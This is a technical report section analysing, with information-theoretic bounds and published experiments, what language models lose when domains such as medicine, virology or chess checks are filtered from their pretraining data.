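S could be a label recording whether each text is about virology. If one text in a hundred is, the label has only 0.08 bits of entropy. Low leakage would mean that nobody can tell from the model's hidden states whether its input is about virology. Excluding virology texts from training doesn't achieve this, because a text full of unfamiliar terms is easy to recognise. Developers rarely want such low leakage anyway, since a model has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a marker in front of hazardous sentences during training, so that the model can distinguish them from other text but keeps the knowledge they contain. Low leakage about the label is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, as the results for RMU on invented authors showed.

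S could instead be the facts of the domain, such as which family each virus belongs to and how long it survives on a door handle, and might have millions of bits of entropy. Low leakage then means that full access to the weights would hardly help someone guess the facts. Because mutual information is an average, a leakage of one per cent of H(S) could be a faint hint about every fact or complete knowledge of one fact in a hundred.

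S could also be the skill of using those facts, for example to plan an experiment. Ordinary mutual information measures skill badly. In chess, the rules and the position determine which moves are legal, so the legal moves have zero entropy for anyone who knows both, even a player who can't work them out. Usable information counts only what an observer with limited abilities can extract, so it does distinguish good players from bad ones. Low leakage of a skill therefore has to mean low usable information, and the amount depends on which observer the developer has in mind.

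A model that hasn't learned certain facts can still use them well when they appear in its prompt. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on text from which cues about specific entities had been removed. When the prompt contained the relevant facts, these models answered questions better than ordinary models did. They were also up to 10.4 per cent more accurate on a test of detecting unsupported answers. A model trained without virology might likewise make good use of virology supplied in its prompt.

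Inside a model, however, knowing a fact and using it are hard to separate. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model had a single store of facts, a fact it could recall in one format should also have been available in any other format it had mastered, but in 48 per cent of 1,031 cases it was not. They also found small sets of components whose removal damaged one fact in one format and left the same fact almost intact in the others. A test that uses a single format can therefore miss facts that the model can recall in another.

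### The tax for an ideal predictor

Let S be the facts. Consider an ideal learner with unlimited computing power that starts with the right probabilities for every possible set of facts and every text people might write. The calculation of its capability tax below is original to this report and uses only standard identities. It is not a published theorem about filtering.

Under log loss, the learner's lowest expected loss on W is H(W|D) if it has read D, and H(W|D,S) if it also knows the facts. Ignorance of the facts therefore costs

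H(W|D) − H(W|D,S) = I(S;W|D)

Conditional mutual information is symmetric in S and W, so the tax also equals H(S|D) − H(S|D,W), and

I(S;W|D) ≤ H(S|D)

The prediction loss that not knowing the facts adds on a text cannot exceed the uncertainty about those facts that remains once D is known. Jiao and colleagues extend their uniqueness result to conditional mutual information as the measure of how much a reader who already has some information gains from more.

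For example, let S be which of eight organs produces a certain hormone, with each equally likely, so that H(S) = 3 bits. The developer excludes the medical texts that state the answer, but the retained biochemistry texts rule out six of the organs, leaving one bit of uncertainty. A retained article on sports nutrition then names the organ. The learner's loss on that word is one bit higher than if it had known the answer. If the article names the organ again, there is no extra loss, because the learner has just read it. The extra loss averages 0.001 bits per token over 1,000 tokens, and it is zero on an unrelated article, such as one about medieval churches.

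The limit H(S|D) applies to each text separately if the model's weights are fixed. If a hundred articles name the organ, a learner that keeps learning from them loses one bit in total, but a model with fixed weights loses one bit on every article.

A developer would normally compare the filtered model with one trained on the excluded texts as well, and those texts teach more than facts. If E determines S, the chain rule gives the full tax as

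I(E;W|D) = I(S;W|D) + I(E;W|D,S)

The last term covers everything else a learner would have learned from the excluded texts, such as grammar, arithmetic and any unrelated material that the filter removed by mistake. For an ideal learner, it should be close to zero if the filter is precise and D is large, because the learner can also learn grammar and arithmetic from the retained texts.

### What the retained texts imply

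The ideal learner still has I(S;D) bits of information about the excluded facts, because D can imply facts that it never states. A real model T trained only on D can't have more than this, because the data processing inequality gives I(S;T) ≤ I(S;D). In the hormone example, the ideal learner has two of the three bits.

The chain rule connects this residual knowledge to the tax:

I(S;D) + I(S;W|D) = I(S;D,W) ≤ H(S)

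Anything the learner has already inferred from D cannot add to its loss on W. Retained texts that let it infer some of the excluded facts therefore make exclusion less effective, but they also lower the limit on how much exclusion can increase that loss. To hide the organ completely, the developer would have to drop the biochemistry texts too. That would raise the extra loss on the nutrition article from one bit to three and make the model worse at biochemistry. *DETER* (2026) describes the same dilemma for filters in general, since a stricter filter removes more of both the unwanted and the wanted material.

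The lower bound for a single target gives the same result here. With a leakage ε of 2 bits, the tax is at least I(S;W) − ε = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

### Three predictions

The calculation predicts almost no increase in loss on texts far from the excluded domain, because S doesn't help predict them once the learner has read D. Protein models fit this prediction. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), leaving all viral proteins out of the pretraining data changed the loss on other proteins by no more than about 0.012 bits.

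Excluding a domain should worsen prediction mostly in adjacent subjects, where retained texts depend on the excluded facts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) attributes a compute penalty of 7 per cent to this effect in subjects related to biology, even with a weak filter. The same should hold within a text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that removing a capability raises the loss mostly on the words relevant to it, though its illustration uses only one short sentence per domain.

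Finally, residual knowledge should appear wherever the retained texts imply the excluded facts. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out intermediate reasoning. The distances determine the city's location, so here D contained nearly all of S.

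Deleting only the sentences that state a fact leaves clues to it in the rest of the text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, but the model could still recall many of the facts in Persian. They suspect it pieced them together from neighbouring sentences. A broader cut based on the subject alone removed 8.5 per cent of the Persian tokens and reduced recall. Removing a similar number of tokens at random left the evidence in place, so they attribute the drop to the lost evidence rather than the smaller corpus.

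The closest test of the inference limit uses chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games in which nobody gives check, then showed them the first check of a new game. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played highest in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on games with checks. Much of this accuracy may come from general chess judgement, since a good move often looks good whether or not the king is under attack.

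A stricter test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the legal move in one position was illegal in the other. A model that ignored the board would never choose correctly in both. The smallest model trained without checks chose correctly in both positions in 65 per cent of pairs and the largest in 78 per cent, compared with at least 93 per cent for models trained with checks. The models trained without checks had therefore learned a good deal about answering a check from the retained games, and the largest had learned more than the smallest.

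Much of this knowledge seems to come from closely related positions, in which the king is not in check but some moves are illegal because they would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal for these positions, their estimate of how much the rest of the data contributed to responding to check fell by 63 per cent. Withholding it for other groups of positions lowered the estimate by 19 or 33 per cent, roughly in line with the share of positions affected.

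They also invented a false rule by scrambling the correct replies to a check. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn the true rule and the scrambled one. Models that had already trained without either rule needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one. For the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the ratio was 12, compared with 1.3 from scratch. The theory predicts this gap, because an ideal learner has only H(S|D) bits left to learn about the true facts, while D contains little information about a scrambled version. However, the models in these experiments had read the withheld replies and capitals as context, although they had never trained to predict them, so some of the head start may have come from the withheld material itself.

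### How real learners differ from the ideal

Real models have limited computing power and learn from limited data, and real filters make mistakes. These departures move the tax in different directions.

| Departure from the ideal | Effect on the tax | Effect on knowledge of the excluded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded texts also teach general skills | raises it | little |
| The retained corpus is small | raises it | lowers it |
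| The filter removes unrelated text | raises it | little |
| The filter misses some domain text | lowers it | raises it |
| The model can't work out what D implies | raises it | lowers it |
| The model can't use the facts to predict W | lowers it | little |
| The model has limited capacity | lowers it, sometimes below zero | lowers it |

Shared skills matter most when little text remains. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model trained from scratch on a narrow set of retained texts never learned to write ordinary language and scored close to zero. The problem should hardly matter with a large general corpus.

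Filters often make errors because domain knowledge tends to appear in short passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a filter that removes whole documents has to discard many harmless tokens to catch these passages. If a filter misses some domain text, even a small remainder can teach a model a lot. Marosi and Antal cut texts about the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their usual share, and a 7-billion-parameter model still predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model at the same general level.

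The chess models also show how a real learner can fail to draw an inference. A player can't block a check from a knight, so they have to move the king or capture the knight. After training on 3,072 replies to knight checks, a model put 90 per cent of its probability on legal moves in new knight-check positions, up from 57 per cent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the figure fell from 39 to 35 per cent. The same rule covers both cases, but the model had learned only the kind of reply it had practised.

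### When leaving a domain out helps

Removing a domain from the training data can't improve an ideal learner's predictions, because conditional mutual information is never negative. Real models, however, can improve when a domain is removed. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without its program code, and with and without its mathematics. They kept the number of training tokens fixed by using more of the other domains.

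The model with code scored 14 per cent lower on mathematics benchmarks than the model without it. The difference was negligible on school-level word problems but large on hard ones (47 per cent on a set of olympiad problems). Mathematics raised programming scores by 37 per cent on competition problems but lowered them by 17 per cent on a test of reasoning about code.

These results don't contradict the identity, which keeps D fixed, because this experiment replaced the code with more training on the retained texts. The definition of code also matters. Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept texts that mix code with explanation, which they believe provide most of the benefit to reasoning. With those texts still in D, pure code adds little. A developer who removed both might see a much larger loss.

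*ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), offers more evidence that limited capacity causes some of this interference. For pairs drawn from 38 languages, they compared a model trained half on each language with a model trained on only one. Their transfer score is zero if the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, and positive if it needs fewer. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so the second language usually slowed learning, but less so when the two were similar. Adding languages did less harm in larger models, as expected if limited capacity is the cause.

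Transfer was also largely symmetric, so two languages that helped each other did so about equally. Mutual information between two bodies of text is symmetric too. But languages are a special case, because people can say most of the same things in different languages. A specialised subject may depend much more on a general one than the general one depends on it.

### Compute ratio

Losses in bits per token are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into training compute. The compute ratio is the fraction of a baseline's training compute at which the baseline reaches the same loss as the modified model. A ratio of 0.5 means half the compute would have been enough to reach that loss without the exclusion. The penalty in *Beyond Data Filtering* is one minus this ratio, so a penalty of 7 per cent corresponds to a ratio of 0.93.

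Converting the ratio back into loss requires a scaling law. Loss on new text falls with training compute C approximately as

loss = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, and the second term is the reducible loss. If the compute ratio is r, the modified model's reducible loss is a(rC)^(−b), which is r^(−b) times the baseline's.

| Compute ratio | Rise in reducible loss if b = 0.05 | Rise if b = 0.10 |
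|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 0.93 | 0.36% | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 1/7,000 | 56% | 142% |

The exponent of 0.05 is illustrative but realistic. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, give typical exponents of 0.06 for the number of weights and 0.20 for the number of training tokens. If a developer divides compute optimally between weights and tokens, the exponent for compute is 0.06 × 0.20 / 0.26 = 0.046.

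Because the exponent is so small, tiny increases in loss correspond to noticeable amounts of compute. Suppose that the reducible loss is one bit per token. The nutrition article's extra loss of 0.001 bits per token raises it by 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.98. A rise of one per cent gives a ratio of 0.82. Even a ratio of 1/7,000 corresponds to a rise of only 0.56 bits per token. The model still predicts most of the text, since even a text on an unknown subject consists largely of ordinary language. Measuring a ratio of 0.99 reliably would require knowing the reducible loss to better than 0.05 per cent, and two runs of the same training could easily differ by more than that.

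### Forecasting the cost from measured transfer

Some scaling laws include transfer between domains, and developers could use them to forecast how much predictive performance a model would lose by knowing little about one domain. In the law that Longpre and colleagues propose, each token in the target language counts as one token of effective data, and each token in another language counts as τ tokens. Repeated tokens count for progressively less.

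Suppose the same law holds for subjects, with the excluded domain supplying 1 per cent of all tokens, τ equal to 0.5 for the retained subjects, and a data exponent of 0.20. Dropping the domain then raises the part of the reducible loss that depends on data by 0.1 per cent. If the developer replaces the missing tokens with new retained text, that part falls by 0.1 per cent instead. Whether the measured loss rises or falls can thus depend on whether an experiment fixes the retained corpus or the number of training tokens. If the developer has to repeat old text because there is no new text left, the gain is smaller.

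In this law, τ is an average over a whole target. The information-theoretic tax varies widely between texts, because one retained text may depend heavily on an excluded fact and the next not at all. The average τ can therefore be near zero even when prediction gets much worse in a small adjacent subject.

*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) allows transfer from one domain to another to differ from transfer in the reverse direction, but restricts both to values between 0 and 1, which rules out interference. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss from each domain's share of the training data, using a law fitted to models with fewer than a billion weights and applied to models with about 8 billion. Setting one share to zero in such a law would forecast the tax, though for a very small domain the forecast would probably be smaller than the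 law's error.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated transfer from 52 existing models with known training data, for eight domains and 11 benchmarks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the exponent for data was 0.45 with a full mixture of domains and 0.18 without code. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce the part of the loss that depends on data to 35 per cent of its former value with the full mixture, and to 66 per cent without code. If these estimates are right, the compute ratio on an excluded domain falls as training grows. The chess experiments are consistent with this. Early in training, models without the training signal for checks gave legal escapes about 13 per cent of the odds given by models trained with that signal, at the same loss on other positions. Later in training, the figure was 1.4 per cent.

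They also found that some domains help more in combination, with the largest joint effects coming from code with science and code with mathematics. The two coins behave the same way, since the second is more informative about the number of heads to someone who has seen the first. Retaining more data always lowers the limit H(S|D) on average, but it can raise the tax itself, because a reader who knows more about neighbouring subjects may be able to use the missing facts better.

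This positive interaction between code and mathematics seems to conflict with the harm that Zhao, Fang and colleagues found. The studies may define code differently, and the estimates from existing models are correlations. Hamidieh and colleagues tested their estimates by training small models on the mixtures they predicted to be best and worst for three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, but it lost to a balanced mixture in one of them, and in another the predicted worst mixture beat the balanced one. The estimates are good enough to rank very different mixtures, but probably not to predict a performance loss of a fraction of a per cent.

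### A published bound on forgetting

Whereas these laws forecast a cost, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* proves a lower bound for removing knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. If the score on the unwanted material has to fall by γ, then under the paper's assumptions the score on other material falls by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants. A bound of this form follows if the weights have to move a distance of at least γ/K, and if moving them by a distance d lowers the other score by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d. It is positive only when γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ. Large networks usually have many directions in which the weights can move without much effect on other outputs. If the forgetting can use one of these, μ is close to zero and the bound no longer guarantees any cost.

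The bound has no term for how much the two subjects have in common. It can therefore imply that making a model forget hormones worsens its predictions about medieval churches, even though I(S;W|D) is zero for that pair. The two results can both be correct, because the bound describes moving a trained model's weights away from good values, while I(S;W|D) compares the best possible predictors with and without the facts. A developer who leaves the domain out from the start has no trained model to damage, so the only losses are the information-theoretic one and those caused by imperfect training.

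## Removing medicine from a language model's training data

In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which measures what language models lose when medicine is removed from their training data. It is the most detailed such study for a broad domain. They used medicine as a proxy for more dangerous subjects because models of the size they could afford to train show little ability in those subjects. They wanted the models to retain biology, which is closely related to medicine, and used papers on other sciences and philosophy as a distant control.

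The definition of medicine affects all the results. Rathi and Radford counted diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. The retained texts therefore contain a good deal of information about disease. For instance, an article on epidemiology may explain that cholera spreads through water.

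The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web text, even the largest unfiltered model did badly in medicine, so filtering would have had little medical ability to remove. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The amount of training text was proportional to the number of weights, so the largest model took about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

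### Labelling single tokens

Medical knowledge is scattered across the web. Only 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37 per cent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A model can also learn a lot from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite an earlier model that learned basic French from phrases in English pages, although its developers had tried to remove French text. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled individual tokens as well as whole documents.

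They started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's hidden states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. One language model described each feature in words and another judged whether the description was medical, which left 600 medical features. The labels then came from three steps:

1. Label a token medical if at least two medical features are far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
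2. Label its neighbour medical too if at least one medical feature is active there at all.
3. Repeat the second step until no more tokens qualify.

The second step catches whole phrases. In an instruction to insert a catheter, the verb matters as well as the noun.

This procedure takes too much compute to run on a whole training corpus, so Rathi and Radford used it on a sample and trained a classifier on the result that takes less compute to run. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may depend on the words before it or after it. It reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags), and a perfect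 score is 1.

They compared three filters:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

A model can still learn some medicine when medical tokens are masked. If a story mentions an aneurysm and then says that the patient died, a model that learns to predict "died" also learns something about aneurysms. The chess models had a similar advantage, since their context included the withheld moves. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

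### Medical loss against biology loss

Rathi and Radford varied the classifiers' thresholds so that the filters removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million weights at each setting. They plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its loss on biology papers, which gives one measured curve for token filtering and another for document filtering. At any given medical loss, the models with token filtering had the lower biology loss. The paper plots these curves but doesn't tabulate the values.

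The privacy funnel suggests why, since a good release discards what bears on S and as little else as possible. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but the token labels marked only half the tokens in them as medical. If these documents were of average length, the filter removed about 9 per cent of the corpus for no benefit. It also left medical tokens in at least 59 per cent of the original documents, since 77 per cent contained some and it removed only 18 per cent.

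Document filtering thus discards some unrelated text, which worsens prediction, and misses some medical text, which leaves the model less ignorant of medicine. In the chain rule for the full tax, the first error adds to I(E;W|D,S), the value of the excluded texts to a reader who already knows the medical facts. The second adds to I(S;D), the information the retained corpus contains about those facts. Releasing both or neither of the two fair bits was wasteful for the same reason.

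### A slowdown of 7,000 times

With token removal, the largest model's loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because added compute improved the filtered models less on medicine than it improved the unfiltered ones.

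An unfiltered model with 1/30 of the compute would have about 330 million weights, well inside the range that Rathi and Radford trained. With 1/7,000 of the compute, it would have about 22 million, well below their smallest model. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to rest on extending the baseline's curve beyond the measured points, and it is less certain than the 30-fold figure. Under the scaling law, even a 7,000-fold slowdown need not raise the loss by much.

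Log loss can also exaggerate how much medical knowledge a filtered model lacks. A model that has never had to predict "aneurysm" learns to give the word almost no probability. If it gives the word one chance in a million where an unfiltered model gives one in a thousand, its loss on that word is about ten bits higher, even if its hidden states contain just as much information about aneurysms. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that log loss favours their token filters for this reason, so they also tested the largest models on exams and open-ended questions.

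The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. They had first received extra training on general multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain the low scores. Biology scores fell slightly under token filtering, while scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not visibly change. The comparison covers only models with 1.8 billion weights, because smaller models did too badly on the exams even without filtering.

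The open questions were common search-engine queries. An AI judge found answers from the models with token filtering three to four times less likely to be relevant or coherent, and ten to twenty times less likely to be correct (the paper gives different figures in different places). When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The document-filtered model correctly connected botulism with contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, as one would expect if it had learned some medicine from passages left in other documents.

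### What the retained subjects lose

Rathi and Radford use mostly plots to show how much filtering worsens prediction of retained text. *DETER* reports numbers because it repeats both kinds of filtering as baselines for its own method. The table shows the increase in loss over an unfiltered model, in nats per token. Each cell lists document filtering first and token removal second. For the three sets of questions, the loss is on the text of the correct answer.

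| Weights | Retained web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 / +0.02 | +0.03 / +0.16 | +0.49 / +0.80 | +1.39 / +2.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 / +0.03 | −0.10 / −0.05 | +0.30 / +0.61 | +1.24 / +2.47 |
| 521 million | −0.02 / +0.03 | +0.01 / +0.12 | +0.40 / +0.72 | +1.37 / +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | −0.02 / +0.06 | +0.03 / +0.12 | +0.44 / +1.01 | +1.27 / +3.04 |

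The first column is the capability tax on general text. It is slightly negative for document filtering, which would be impossible for an ideal learner if the retained corpus were fixed. Here the training length was fixed instead. The filter removed 20 per cent of the tokens and other documents replaced them, so the filtered model read a quarter more retained text than the unfiltered one.

The transfer law that Longpre and colleagues proposed for languages gives about the right size for this effect. Suppose, as before, that a medical token is worth half a retained one and that the data exponent is 0.20, and let the part of the loss that depends on data be one natural unit. The law then predicts that replacing the filtered fifth of the corpus lowers the loss by 0.02, and that hiding 15 per cent of the tokens without replacing them, as the token filter did in the three smaller models, raises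 it by 0.02. The measured changes were a fall of 0.02 to 0.03 and a rise of 0.02 to 0.03. For the largest model, where the token filter hid 20 per cent, the predicted rise is again 0.02, but the measured rise was 0.06. The inputs are round numbers that nobody fitted to medical text, so I would not read much into the agreement beyond the signs and rough sizes.

Part of the positive tax under token removal may be an intended effect of removing medicine rather than a tax. The retained documents in this test still contain medical tokens, which a model without medicine is supposed to predict badly. If 3 per cent of the tokens were medical and the loss on each rose by one unit, those tokens alone would raise the average loss by 0.03.

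A small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If the reducible loss is one nat, a rise of 0.03 nats is equivalent to training with about 74% of the compute if the scaling exponent is 0.10, and about 55% if it is 0.05. A filter with no visible effect on general exam scores could therefore waste a quarter or more of the training compute. These estimates are very uncertain because neither the reducible loss nor the exponent is known for these models.

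Token removal reduced performance in biology much more. At 521 million weights, it made each token of a correct biology answer about half as probable on average, and each token of a correct medical answer about one-fourteenth as probable. Some of the loss in biology is probably intended, since biology exams usually include human physiology, which counts as medicine here. The same problem arose with the image generators, where a labrador was both a neighbour of the target and an example of it.

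In this table, the damage to medicine is about three to four times the damage to biology under either filter, whereas token filtering had a clear advantage in the sweep. But the token filter does almost twice as much damage to medicine here. To match it, a document filter would have to remove more text, and the extra cuts would probably take a growing share of biology. The table has only one setting of each filter at each size, which isn't enough to tell which filter would spare more biology at equal damage to medicine. Its results are also for exam answers, whereas the sweep used scientific papers.

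The document filter in *DETER* shows that removing nearly all medical text can also make a model worse at predicting text in other fields. It caught 99 per cent of medical documents, but only 45 per cent of the documents it removed were medical. At 113 million weights, it raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical papers, even though its target was medicine.

### The models can still recognise medicine

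Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. If S is the label "medical or not", the filters hardly reduced the information that a simple observer can extract about S, as expected.

In a harder test, probes on models with 61 million weights had to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. They did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on either the unfiltered or the document-filtered model. Token filtering thus removed much of what separates one medical topic from another but kept the distinction between medicine and other subjects. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't.

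The boundary is useful for training a model to refuse medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Perhaps the medical passages in its retained documents made it harder for the model to distinguish unfamiliar topics from familiar ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

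The probes and refusals don't measure how many medical facts remain. Exam scores near chance are better evidence that few do, though they too come from a restricted observer, who sees only the option the model ranks first. Filtered models also resist retraining on medicine better than unlearned models do, although further training on medical text does restore the missing knowledge.

### How the predictions fared

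Removing medicine from the training data reduced performance little or not at all in distant subjects and more in neighbouring ones, as the theory predicted. The compute ratio also fell as models grew, which agrees with the transfer estimates and the chess experiments.

The prediction about residual knowledge is harder to check. A filtered model may identify food as a source of botulism because the retained texts imply it, or because the filter missed a sentence that states it. Rathi and Radford's experiments with bad labels suggest that missed text matters a great deal. Randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. Delaying the filter until 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Isolating the effect of inference would require a corpus with no missed medical text,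 which no classifier can guarantee.

An inaccurate classifier can still filter well if the developer lowers its threshold until it catches nearly all medical text. The model then has to learn the retained subjects from the text that is left, and larger models do this better. This agrees with the theory, in which discarding unrelated text does less harm when the remaining corpus teaches the same skills. But aggressive filtering still raised the loss on retained text at every model size.

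### How close is the measured curve to the frontier?

Nobody has computed a theoretical frontier for this corpus. That would require the joint distribution of medical facts and all other text, or at least a good estimate of how much the facts help to predict biology. The measured curves show what some filters achieved. The best possible curve must be at least as good, so the measured curves give an upper bound on the smallest achievable tax, but no lower bound.

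For subjects far from medicine, removing the medical data barely worsened the model's measured predictions. An ideal learner can't do better without that data than with it, so little room for improvement remains. The bound is nearly tight for these subjects, but only because it is close to zero.

For biology the gap could be large. Rathi and Radford repeatedly improved their classifier and removed the same share of tokens with each version. The better classifiers gave better combinations of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, so the earlier curves were not the best possible, and there is no reason to think the last one is. The final classifier still disagreed with 11 per cent of the labels, which were themselves noisy. Token filtering also outperformed document filtering, which is further evidence that much of the biology loss under document filtering was avoidable.

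One could try to estimate the unavoidable part of a filtered model's extra loss on biology by putting relevant medical passages in its prompt before a biology text. If these passages reduced the loss more than irrelevant passages of the same length, the difference would suggest how much of the extra loss comes from missing facts rather than missing practice in biology. A small model may use its prompt poorly, so the estimate could be too low. It would still be more informative about tightness than another filter with a slightly better curve.

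## Removing small dual-use domains from training data

Medicine appears in most educational web pages, but the subjects that worry developers most, such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, take up much less text. These domains are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. In July 2026, Ethan Roland, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which measures how models perform when such domains are missing from their training.

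### Four domains in one per cent of the text

For a model with 800 million weights, the core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. The four forget domains had 40 million tokens each, which together equalled 1 per cent of the core data. Three were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The core included general papers so that a model trained without virology papers would still learn what a scientific paper looks like.

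Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one domain each. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), approximates all five in a single training run. It adds four small modules to each layer of the network, one per domain. Virology papers pass through the shared weights and the virology module. Training on these papers always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Deleting the module after training should leave a model with little knowledge of virology. A developer can delete any combination of the four modules, so one run provides 16 models.

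The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on core text, and GRAM did nearly as well. With its virology module, the GRAM model reached about 0.98 on virology. GRAM and filtering had similar ratios on the domains meant to be removed, clearly below those for retained domains. The paper shows these lower ratios only in a chart, but as a guide to their size, a single GRAM run with 200 million weights had a ratio of 0.69.

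The small size of the domains could by itself explain a ratio of 0.99 on core text. If training on a virology token improved predictions of core text as much as training on a core token does, dropping all four domains without replacing them would be like stopping training 1 per cent early. The ratio would be much lower only if the excluded tokens improved those predictions more than core tokens do, which is unlikely.

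A difference of 0.01 is also close to the smallest this kind of experiment can detect. The researchers trained the unfiltered model with 200 million weights in two ways, with each update using text from either a mixture of domains or a single domain. Using a single domain lowered the compute ratio to 0.95 on core text and 0.76 on the four small domains. The drop on core text was larger than the one filtering caused in the larger model.

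### Forgetting deepens as models grow

The scaling study covers seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, trained on between 1 and 99 billion core tokens. The forget domains always add another 1 per cent. In the configuration that keeps virology and drops the other three domains, the ratio on the dropped domains falls steadily as the models grow, while the ratio on core text hardly changes. GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering, except for a jump on virology at 5 billion weights, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they mixed text within updates. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

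Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly generic language, which they can learn just as well from core text. Larger models have already learned most of that, so more of their further improvement on nuclear physics comes from learning the physics itself, which a filtered model can't do.

Some invented numbers show how strongly this affects the ratio. The paper fits the baseline's loss with a power law that has no irreducible part. If a model's loss is a fraction x above the baseline's, then approximately

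compute ratio = (1 + x)^(−1/b)

where b is the exponent. Suppose that training lowers a small model's loss on physics papers from 10 bits per token to 5, and that a filtered model reaches 5.1. With b = 0.05, its ratio is 0.67. Now suppose that a larger model reaches 4 bits and its filtered counterpart 4.2. The ratio is then 0.38, although the filtered model still achieves 97 per cent of the improvement.

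The explanation also fits the calculation for an ideal learner, since as models grow, the gap should approach I(E;W|D), the full value of the excluded texts.

By the same reasoning, however, filtering should also do more harm to predictions in neighbouring subjects as models grow, because a larger unfiltered model is better at using virology to predict immunology. The flat trend on core text doesn't test this, because about 83 per cent of the core is general web text and 15 per cent is code. A growing loss in one neighbouring science would hardly affect the average.

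### What a model can still predict about a forgotten topic

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 26 million weights on two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. The forget domains were the first four topics alphabetically. A model trained on data filtered to remove all of these except "Alien Encounters" had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.65 on "A Deadline or Time Limit". The average over all forgotten topics was 0.78.

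By the formula above, a model with a ratio of 0.65 has a loss only about 2 per cent higher than the baseline's if b is 0.05, and 4 per cent higher if b is 0.10. The ratio does not mean that the model has learned 65 per cent as much about deadlines as the baseline. A story about a deadline consists mostly of words that could appear in any children's story. When asked to continue a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside, the unfiltered model wrote about a spaceship landing. A model trained without the alien stories wrote about a dancing broomstick and a talking robot, in equally fluent English.

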